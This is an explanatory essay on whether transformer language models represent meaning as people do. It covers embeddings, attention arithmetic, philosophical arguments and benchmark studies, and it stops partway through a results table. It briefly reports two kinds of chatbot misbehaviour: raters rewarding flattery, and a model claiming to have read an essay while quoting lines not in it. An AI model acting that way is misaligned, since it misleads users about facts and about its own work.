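# Do transformers represent meaning the way people do? The claim and the evidence

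## The claim, and how a transformer turns words into vectors

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. It writes by choosing one of those words, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Nearly all current models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are transformers, a type of neural network that a team at Google introduced in 2017. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units, and training adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between those units. A transformer turns every word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and all its later steps are arithmetic on these lists. Researchers disagree about whether the vectors capture what words mean and, if so, whether they do it the way human minds do.

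Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, makes the boldest claim that transformers represent meaning the way people do. In an August 2024 keynote, he said that "we understand language in much the same way as these large language models" (Buntz, *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*, 2024). The abstract of his June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, repeats the claim and adds that the models are by far the best available account of how people understand language.

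Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, holds the opposite view. The slides for Bender's February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), describe language models as systems trained to predict strings, whose "only input is form", meaning the marks or sounds themselves, apart from anything they are about. On this view, a learner with access only to form picks up only patterns in form. In a public debate in March 2025, Bender also argued that a chatbot's output makes sense only because the people talking to it make sense of it, according to the Computer History Museum's summary, *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). Bender's opponent in the debate, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, did not take Hinton's side either, because Bubeck thinks the models are intelligent but not in the same way as humans.

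### Hinton's reasoning

Hinton's case starts from a very small network from 1985. It had about 1,000 weights, learned from roughly 100 examples and predicted the last word of a three-word string. Each string stated a fact from one of two family trees by naming a person, a relationship such as "father" or "aunt", and the person who stands in that relationship. Hinton says he meant the network as a theory of how people learn what words mean, not as language technology.

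The theory joins two older accounts of meaning. The first, which Hinton traces to 1930s psychology, treats a word's meaning as a bundle of features. "Lion" and "tiger" are close in meaning because both animals are large, carnivorous and feline. The second, which Hinton calls structuralist and associates with symbolic AI (programming machines with explicit symbols and rules), treats a word's meaning as its relations to other words, through the propositions it occurs in and the roles it has there. The two accounts seem to conflict, because only the first can describe "lion" without mentioning other words.

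In the 1985 network, the features of words and the relations between words became two parts of one process. Each word began with random numbers for its features. The network converted the first two words of a string into features, let those features interact through its weights, and predicted the features of the third word. It then used its prediction errors to correct both the features and the weights. The relations between words thus shaped the features, which could then regenerate those relations. According to the University of Bristol abstract, the network stored no sentences, yet it correctly completed some that it had never seen. It was small enough for Hinton to examine its units, and he found that some had come to track a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family, although no training string named any of these.

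Hinton's 1986 paper *Learning distributed representations of concepts* contrasts representing a concept as a pattern spread over many neurons with the idea that the brain reserves a neuron for each concept. The usual example of the second idea is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. The spellings of "big" and "large" don't show that the words have similar meanings, so a network has to develop internal codes that put them close together.

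Hinton extends the claim to today's large language models by arguing that they descend from the network with 1,000 weights. In his account, they also turn words into features, let the features interact over many layers and predict the features of the next word, and "that is understanding". If this is a definition, it is easy to show that the models understand, and even the small network would understand, within its two families. The difficulty is then all in showing that people do the same thing.

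For that half, the support Buntz reports is fairly thin. Hinton argues that symbolic AI researchers, who hold that people understand by applying symbolic rules, never got their approach to work. But the failure of one rival theory doesn't rule out others, such as the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that human language grows out of innate structures that AI systems lack. Hinton also argues that people and models make similar errors, because people reconstruct memories instead of retrieving them and models produce false statements in a similar way. His example is John Dean, who testified in the Watergate affair about White House meetings that, in Hinton's telling, never happened. The similarity is suggestive, but very different systems could have the same weakness. Kennington, in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is more cautious, holding that nobody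 can simply assume the models capture meaning as people do.

### Tokens, prediction and embeddings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The cat sat on the mat" makes six tokens if each word counts as one; a rare word may break into several. The model gives a probability to a whole sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T by multiplying the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

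P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The vertical bar means "given". The model trains on text that has no labels for what the words mean. The computer hides the next token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the computer then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

A model that predicts text well across a large part of the internet has to get many other tasks right. For example, Schüle points out in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2024) that the right continuation of "what is the capital of France?" is "Paris", and that the right continuation of an instruction to translate "sea otter" into French is "loutre de mer". Chatbots are later trained with human feedback as well. Schüle thinks this mostly adjusts the output and leaves the internal representation of language as it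 was, but the evidence comes from earlier GPT models, and Schüle notes that other philosophers disagree.

Older language models got their probabilities by counting. If "chips" often follows "fish and" in a collection of texts, then "chips" is a good prediction. Hinton accuses critics of having this sort of autocomplete in mind. Counting works poorly for long sequences because most of them never occur twice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a full table of ten-word sequences could need 10⁵⁰ entries, so counting models typically looked back only about three words.

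Neural language models avoid the table by using embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to tokens before processing the context. When tokens have similar embeddings, one training example can affect the probabilities of a very large number of related sentences. For example, if "cat" and "dog" have similar embeddings, training on "the cat sat on the mat" also raises the probability of "the dog sat on the rug", even if that sentence never appears in the training text.

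"Cat" and "dog" occur in similar contexts, so they call for much the same predictions. A model trained on prediction can therefore give them similar vectors with little loss of accuracy. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea now known as the distributional hypothesis. The pattern is imperfect, since opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also occur in similar contexts. Bender (2024) accepts that similar distribution is a clue to similar meaning, but objects that distribution also carries a lot of other information, including social biases, and that a model of word distribution has "nothing like understanding".

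Word2Vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, is the best-known program for making standalone embeddings. It moves a small window along a text and trains a shallow network to predict a word's neighbours from the word, or the word from its neighbours. Users keep the vectors and discard the predictions. They usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is the dot product (multiply matching components and add up the results) divided by the product of the two lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

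Word2Vec became famous for arithmetic on word vectors. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The usual test excludes the three input words as answers, and without that rule the nearest word is often "king" itself. Going from "man" to "woman" shifts the vector in roughly the same direction as going from "uncle" to "aunt". This is the simplest case of a feature as a direction, in which the model encodes a property of the input by how far a vector extends along some line through the space.

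Word2Vec's weakness is that its embeddings are static. "Bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank", so that vector has to be some compromise between the two senses.

### Self-attention and hidden states

A transformer also begins with one embedding per token, but then alters it to fit the context. The operation that brings the context in is self-attention, by which each position in a text takes in a weighted mix of information from other positions:

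softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

For every position, the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors, with one row for each position. The T in QKᵀ marks a transpose, which turns the rows of K into columns so that QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Each dot product is a score for how much one position should draw on another.

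Here d is the number of components in a query or key. Dot products tend to get larger as d grows, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range where training works well. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, which turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each position a weighted average of the values. Queries and keys therefore determine how much information moves between two positions, while values determine its content. In a model that generates text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

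In a two-dimensional example, the first number in each word's vector stands for water and the second for money, with bank = (1, 1), river = (2, 0) and savings = (0, 2). The query, key and value matrices are all the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so each word's vector is its own query, key and value.

In "river bank", the dot product of "bank" with itself is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2, and its dot product with "river" is 1×2 + 1×0 = 2. Dividing both by √2 leaves them equal. "Bank" therefore gives itself and its neighbour a weight of one half each:

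½(1, 1) + ½(2, 0) = (1.5, 0.5)

In "savings bank" the same steps give (0.5, 1.5), so this "bank" is closer to money, while the other is closer to water. Before attention the two had identical vectors, with a cosine of 1. Now their dot product is 1.5×0.5 + 0.5×1.5 = 1.5 and each vector has length √2.5, so the cosine is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

The weights are not always equal. Suppose "river" comes after "bank", as in "the bank of the river" with the small words left out. "River" scores 4 with itself and 2 with "bank". Dividing by √2 and applying softmax gives weights of about 0.80 and 0.20, so "river" moves only to about (1.80, 0.20).

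A real layer adds the result of attention to the old vector instead of replacing it. The two uses of "bank" would then be (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), with a cosine of about 0.88, so a single step separates them less than the simple version suggests. Real layers also run several attention operations in parallel, each with its own matrices, followed by a small network that processes each position separately. The attention formula doesn't account for word order, so models need another way to represent it.

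A hidden state is the vector that a model holds for one position at one layer, after context has been mixed in. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers, and each hidden state contained 12,288 numbers. The model uses the last hidden state of the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Schüle reports that in BERT, an earlier transformer from Google, more abstract concepts seem to appear in later layers, though information is spread across the entire model.

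In the example, a person chose the numbers so that one dimension stood for water and the other for money. In a trained model, the numbers emerge from the correction of prediction errors, and a meaningful property need not line up with a single coordinate. Rotating the three example vectors by 45 degrees turns "river" into roughly (1.41, 1.41), "savings" into (−1.41, 1.41) and "bank" into (0, 1.41). The dot products, attention weights and cosines all stay the same, but water is now a diagonal direction, so the first number alone no longer measures how strongly a word relates to water. Researchers therefore have to search for features as directions in the space of hidden states.

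### Four claims in one

Hinton and Bender could agree on all of this arithmetic. They disagree about what it amounts to, and the disagreement is hard to follow because the statement that transformers represent meaning as people do contains four separate claims:

- Presence: the hidden states carry information about what a text is about.
- Use: the model relies on that information when it produces its output.
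- Likeness: the information has the same organisation in the model as in people.
- Explanation: the information accounts for what the model can do.

Information that is present in a model's hidden states and used by the model comes close to what philosophers would call a semantic representation, but a semantic representation must also be able to be wrong. If the hidden state for "bank" encoded the river sense in a sentence about a mortgage, and the model then wrote about a river, the state would have misrepresented the sentence.

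A model's hidden states can contain information that the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, an observer might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it. Similarly, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a chosen property from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but does not show that the model uses it.

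A model may also use the same information as a person without using it in the same way. For example, a child and a language model may both be told that someone moved a toy while its owner was out of the room, then be asked where the owner will look for it. Both may answer correctly by relying on the information about who saw what. Yet the child may simulate the owner's mind, while the model, as Millière and Buckner suggest, may interpolate between patterns from its training text. This fits Bubeck's view that the models are intelligent, but not in the way humans are. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also discusses why AI does not think or reason as humans do, though that is a broader topic than the meaning of words.

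Even if a model organises concepts as people do, that similarity also may not explain its performance. A model could group programming concepts exactly as experienced programmers do and still get a high test score by recalling memorised answers. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4's training data contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest, and that the model did much worse on problems that were not in the data. A human-like organisation of concepts in GPT-4 would not explain that gap, even if it were real.

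Millière and Buckner also warn against the "Re-description Fallacy", which is treating a description of a model's operations as if it settled what the model can do. Saying that a model "only predicts the next token" is an example. Hinton's description of features interacting with features is open to the same objection, at least until someone identifies the features and shows how the output changes when those features change.

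## Arguments about whether meaning can be learned from text alone

The best-known argument that language models can't learn meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with a communicative intent, which is something a person can use the expression to convey. Understanding an utterance means getting from the expression to the intent. Intents usually concern something outside language. For example, a person who says "open the window" wants a particular window to move. Text contains expressions but not intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn how the two are paired.

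The argument is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead the learner only to more Chinese characters. Grounding is the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they concern. Harnad thought that a learner must ground some words through the senses before using them to define others.

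### The octopus and the Java program

Bender and Koller support the argument with a story. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages along an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which can't see the islands, taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and sends its own answers to one of them. These answers work for small talk, and vague praise is enough when the islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from two sticks. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail, because a useful answer depends on knowing what the words refer to.

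Bender and Koller's other example is a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The training data includes no compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) and no sample inputs or outputs. Someone then asks the model to run a program and give the result. Bender and Koller think it would be unreasonable to expect the right answer, since the code alone doesn't show what a computer should do with it.

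The examples combine the claim that text lacks, in principle, the information needed to learn meaning with the prediction that a sensitive enough test will show that the octopus doesn't understand. The prediction has done badly. Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless continuations, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks and can usually work out what a short Java program will print.

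This success doesn't refute the claim about what can be learned in principle, because current chatbots have had much more information than the octopus. The web contains advice about bears and programs printed next to their results. Many models also train on images. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) point out in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that training on human preferences adds information about whether communication succeeded, which ordinary text lacks. A cleaner test of the Java case needs a small model with controlled training data, and researchers have since run such a test with a toy programming language called Karel.

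But the success makes the story much less persuasive, because its point was that the octopus would get caught. A critic can still hold that a model which passes every behavioural test understands nothing, but the octopus is no longer evidence for that view. Researchers were already split before the latest models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

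### Three ways to get meaning without seeing the world

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and what it picks out in the world. They defend conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, including the inferences it takes part in. For example, nobody learns the concepts "prime number" or "justice" by looking at an instance. The theory is close to the structuralist half of Hinton's account. It also implies that determining whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, and that describing its architecture, training data or training objective is not enough.

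The usual objection is that the relations between words don't settle which word means what. If we swap "north" with "south" and "east" with "west" throughout a language, "opposite" and "between" still hold among the same directions. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues for a related reason that even a theory based on inference needs some interaction with the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat". Human concepts also have sensory and motor features, which relations between words may capture only in part. Piantadosi and Hill can partly accept this, because they claim only that the models capture important aspects of meaning.

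Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning needs reference but deny that speakers need contact with a thing to refer to it. Suppose all Luke has ever read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a sentence that falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though everything he believes about Peano fits Gödel better. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in sand would have said nothing about anyone because, unlike Luke, they don't belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

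This view is called externalism because it holds that things outside the speaker's head determine what a word refers to. Its best-known example is the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets believe the same things about "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O here and XYZ there, because those are the liquids each community has been talking about. Putnam also observed that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to people who can.

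On this view, Bender and Koller are wrong to say that a model receives only form. The words it receives have histories of use, which may be enough for reference even if the model has no access to them. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have a decisive argument. They think the answer depends on whether a model belongs to a language community, and they find the common reasons for saying it doesn't unconvincing.

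Saul Kripke, another founder of externalism, thought that a person who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. If Kripke is right, whether a model can refer to things by the names it learns depends on whether it can have this minimal intention. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's account in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) doesn't require intentions. They propose that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received with that word in training. This works better for "Peano" than for "Muhammad", because millions of people share the name Muhammad.

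Even if externalism is right, it gives little support to Hinton's view. It connects a model's words to the world through the history of those words, and that history does not show whether the model organises its concepts as people do.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) instead base their argument on how models are trained, using an account of function that philosophers developed for biology. A heart both pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. Similarly, if training preserves an internal state because it tracks something in the world, then tracking that thing is the state's function. Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences can create such functions when it rewards a model for getting facts right, and they think next-word prediction can too in some limited domains. On this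 account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning.

It is hard to identify what training rewarded. People who rate a chatbot's answers reward true ones, but they also reward flattery and agreement with their mistakes. If a state in the model survived training because it produced answers the raters liked, its function may be to track their opinions rather than the facts. To tell which it tracks, researchers would need cases in which the raters are wrong.

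### What mathematicians can prove about text

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, gave a mathematical version of the Java argument. They began with an objection that Bender and Koller had already considered, which is that the text of published code contains clues about what the code does. Such code often includes assertions, which are lines stating that two expressions have the same value, such as "assert x == 3" after "x = 3", and programmers usually write assertions they expect to be true.

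Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner with more information than any text could provide. The learner can choose any two expressions and any context, ask whether the expressions have the same value in that context, and always get the right answer. It must then assign each expression a representation. A separate program, which can't ask questions, has to determine from two expressions' representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

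The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value, so "2+2" and "4" get the same number.

If values can change with context, the learner may fail. In the proof's example, the language has a hidden constant M, which is either a whole number or infinity, and each program tests whether some number n is less than M. If M is infinite, the test is always true. But if the learner asks about many values of n up to 1,000 and the test is true every time, M could be infinite or it could be 1,001, which would make the test false for n = 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite value of M will fit all the answers.

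The result is less damaging than it sounds. The proof requires the learner to be right in every context, however large the numbers get. If n has an upper limit, a learner can find what it needs to know about M with few questions by repeatedly halving the range. A person who ran the programs and watched the screen would have the same problem as a learner with only text, because they too would see only finitely many results. The theorem therefore concerns the limits of finite evidence at least as much as the limits of text. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

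Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reached a positive result. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible situation in which x is true. They first assume that speakers choose at random, with equal probability, among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability of a text in which y follows x.

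For example, suppose John has either one cat or two, with equal probability, and the only available sentences are "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". A speaker who thinks John has one cat can use only the first sentence. A speaker who thinks he has two cats uses each sentence half the time. The text "at least two, at least one" has probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, and so does "at least two" said twice. The probabilities match, so "at least two" entails "at least one". In the other direction, "at least one, at least two" has probability 1/8, but "at least one" said twice has probability ½ + 1/8 = 5/8, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two". Someone who knew only how often each text occurs could work this out.

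People don't pick true sentences at random, so the main theorem assumes speakers who try to be informative and brief. The test then becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares adding y with stopping. After someone has said y, saying it again adds no information. If x entails y, adding y after x is just as pointless, so the ratios are equal.

Both tests need exact probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimate that getting a usable approximation by counting would take a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but in 2022 Merrill and colleagues doubted that models did this accurately enough for rare text.

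The theorem shows that text by cooperative speakers contains some information about meaning, so the claim that form contains none is false. But this information is about entailment, a relation between sentences that would stay the same if the possible situations were systematically relabelled. The theorem therefore supports conceptual role theory better than it supports word-to-world reference.

Cheng and Cotterell instead ask how often a listener can recover what a speaker meant from an utterance alone. If M is now the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context, the listener's uncertainty divides into two parts:

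H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H measures uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the listener knows the context, and the second is the amount that context would remove. Cheng and Cotterell prove that high uncertainty on the left limits how accurate any system can be, no matter how it represents the utterance or how much text it trained on.

The test used about 905,000 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the context makes it obvious, and 20% of these lines lacked one. The theory predicted that no system could identify the intended pronoun more than about 93% of the time. A simple rule was right 85% of the time by copying the pronoun if it was there and guessing "I" otherwise. Classifiers using the hidden states of six models didn't do much better, even though three of the models had also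 been trained on images.

A person who read one subtitle with no picture and no earlier dialogue would face the same bound. Cheng and Cotterell count the previous conversation as context, and a chatbot normally has access to that conversation. The bound shows how much of communication depends on context, not that models learn less than people from the same evidence.

### Are the outputs meaningless?

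*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but most people would judge that what Sita said is false, so "bat" seems to mean what she intended rather than what best fits the scene.

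The intentions can be implicit. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and that one of these concepts causes her words. They argue that a model can't meet even this condition, partly because it gives "bat" the same vector in both senses.

That is true of the embedding but not of the hidden states, as the "bank" example showed. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite strong evidence that the models distinguish fine-grained word senses. During training, neighbouring words such as "tennis" and "serve" push the hidden state for "racket" in one direction, while "din" and "banging" push it in another. If one of these states corresponds to a single sense and causes the output, it looks rather like what Hattiangadi and Schoubye define as an implicit intention.

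Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs don't have meaning under conceptual role theory either. Suppose "and" gets its meaning from two rules: from A and B separately, infer "A and B"; from "A and B", infer either one. A model might follow both rules, but an AND-gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, has the same pattern and doesn't mean anything. If an engineer reads 1 as "false" and 0 as "true", the same gate computes "or". They conclude that the rules define "and" only if A and B already express propositions, and that a model's outputs don't.

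This is circular as a reply to conceptual role theory. They conclude that the outputs express no propositions because the model lacks the right attitudes, but they have granted, for the sake of argument, a theory on which roles can supply content. That theory needs no other source of meaning for the sentences A and B that "and" joins, because they have roles of their own. People also assert some sentences and withdraw others, which helps to fix what counts as true, whereas nothing in the gate favours one reading of its voltages. The example does show that the pattern of a single word is not enough to determine its meaning.

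Stone and Stojnić give the best reply to the argument as a whole. They argue that words don't need a matching intention even when people use them. A quiz contestant who means to say "cats" may blurt out "rats belong to the family Felidae". The answer is false and earns no point, although the contestant never intended to say "rats". On their account, a word's identity depends on which item the speaker's language system selected and on the chain of use that connects this item to the word's origin. Convention then supplies the meaning. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose moves count as chess moves even though it forms no intention to follow the rules.

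Critics of chatbots also assume that the outputs mean something when they call them false, because a meaningless statement can't be false. In 2025, for example, ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays, then quoted lines that weren't in them.

A slip of the tongue differs somewhat from a chatbot's output because the person who slips has plenty of other intentions. The slip shows that a word can keep its meaning when one intention misfires, but it doesn't show that a system with no intentions at all can produce words. Stone and Stojnić's account of selection and history has to support that further claim. I think their account is enough to resist the conclusion that every output is meaningless.

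Their standard for meaningfulness is also deliberately low. Automatic signs at a railway station meet it, and nobody thinks they represent meaning the way people do.

### When an internal state is a representation

Hinton's claim is about what happens inside the model, so testing it requires a standard for internal states rather than outputs. The conditions already mentioned (information, use and possible error) sum up what philosophers of mind such as Fred Dretske require of a representation. A car's fuel gauge meets all three. Its needle varies with the amount of petrol in the tank, the driver relies on it, and it can be wrong, as when it sticks at "full" while the tank empties.

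Carrying information isn't enough for representation, as the example of the ripples in the pond showed. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye put it, not every effect of a cause represents that cause. A representation must also be capable of error, and a state that stood for whatever produced it could never be wrong. If a frog snaps at a small dark pellet, calling this a mistake assumes that the frog's visual state is supposed to indicate food. Mollo and Millière's functions are meant to establish what a language model's states are supposed to indicate.

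Experiments can check much of this. Probes test whether a model's hidden state contains certain information, and interventions test whether the model uses it, by changing the hidden state and observing whether the output changes to match. Error is easiest to study in small artificial worlds, where the experimenter knows the truth and can check whether a model with a false internal state gives the answers that would be right if that state were true. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick also thinks researchers should settle the grounding question by studying the models' representations, not by thought experiment alone.

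Experiments on hidden states can't settle what a model's words refer to, which is the question the externalists care about. Two models with identical weights, one trained on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, would give the same results in every probe and intervention. If Putnam is right and the models inherit reference from their communities, "water" would still refer to H₂O in the Earth model's outputs and to XYZ in the Twin Earth model's.

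## Behavioural tests: what correct answers do and do not show

The simplest way to find out whether a language model represents meaning is to ask it questions whose answers depend on meaning. Such behavioural tests work on any model, including those whose developers keep the weights private, and people can take them too. But a model may reach the right answer by a method that has little to do with meaning, so the value of a test depends on how well it rules out such methods.

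### Building a test of meaning

In 2012 the computer scientist Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test made up of Winograd schemas. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar allows both readings, and a simple rule such as "pick the first noun" gets only one of the two versions right.

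In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words as the first premise but doesn't entail that hypothesis.

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, went a step further by pairing two contexts with two target sentences. In context C₁ a piano is in front of Ali, and Ali turns left. In C₂ Ali turns right. Target T₁ places the piano to Ali's right, and T₂ places it to Ali's left. A model does well if

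P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

Each target is correct in one context and wrong in the other, so a model can't get both right just by favouring the target that is more common in its training text. Without the contexts, frequency might help a lot, since a model can assign a higher probability to "the fox chased the rabbit" than to "the rabbit chased the fox" just because people write the first more often.

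Ivanova and colleagues made 4,374 such items in 11 areas, from social relations to the behaviour of materials, and gave them to people and to 20 models with freely available weights. Every model did worse than people overall. The models were best at social interactions and worst at spatial relations, and their accuracy varied with surface features such as word frequency, which had little or no effect on people. The largest model had 70 billion weights and all 20 date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

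### How BERT got its answers

Google's BERT did very well on tests of this kind in 2018 and 2019, getting about 84% right on MNLI, a standard collection of natural language inference problems. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that BERT was relying on word overlap. In the MNLI training data, 2,158 examples fitted the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its own words, and only 261 broke it.

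In the HANS test, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise often doesn't entail the hypothesis. BERT nearly always gave the right answer when the premise did entail the hypothesis. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT was right 0% of the time, far worse than guessing. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate whether or not the entailment held, so word overlap probably didn't cause their mistakes.

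BERT probably had the information it needed for HANS but didn't use it. Other research had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that MNLI's examples weren't enough for BERT to learn how this information bears on inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, an increase of roughly 8%, BERT did very well on HANS, but the improvement only partly carried over to sentence types left out of the added examples.

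Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found a different shortcut. Each test item gives a claim, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason, such as "People can choose not to use Google". The system picks which of two assumptions connects them. In this example, the right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, and people without training averaged 80%.

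Many of the answers could be guessed from the word "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and in those items that assumption was correct 61% of the time. Other common words were weaker cues. Niven and Kao trained BERT on the assumptions alone, with no claim or reason, and it still reached 71%. They then added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For example, when the claim became that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct assumption became that all other search engines redirect to it. Every cue word now occurred equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing.

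At about the same time, in 2019, RoBERTa (a version of BERT trained for longer) scored about 90% on the original Winograd schemas after further training on a larger collection of similar problems. The results with HANS and "not" had made such a score much harder to interpret.

### Following objects through a story

Newer tests are meant to measure something closer to ordinary reading. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested whether people and models can keep track of where things are. In one story, Lila puts a postcard into a drawer and notices a letter there. She moves the postcard to a box, then the letter to a bag. The question is where the letter is now.

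The stories had five levels of difficulty, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. A program filled in the names, objects and containers at random. Forty-eight native English speakers took the first four levels, with up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. In one version of the task, people typed the location and models generated it. In the other, people chose between two options, and the researchers checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a continuation in which the character picks up the object from the right container than to one in which she picks it up from a wrong one.

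People scored 75.3% on the first version and 79.3% on the second. When they typed the answer, their accuracy fell from 87.2% at the easiest level to 65.0% at the fourth. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the number of things to track seems to have mattered more.

Pythia and OLMo 2 are families of models with public weights and training data, which makes it possible to compare sizes:

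| | Written answer | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | | 53.5% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | | 89.6% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights, before instruction training | | 88.5% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights, after instruction training | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights, after instruction training | 93.5% | |

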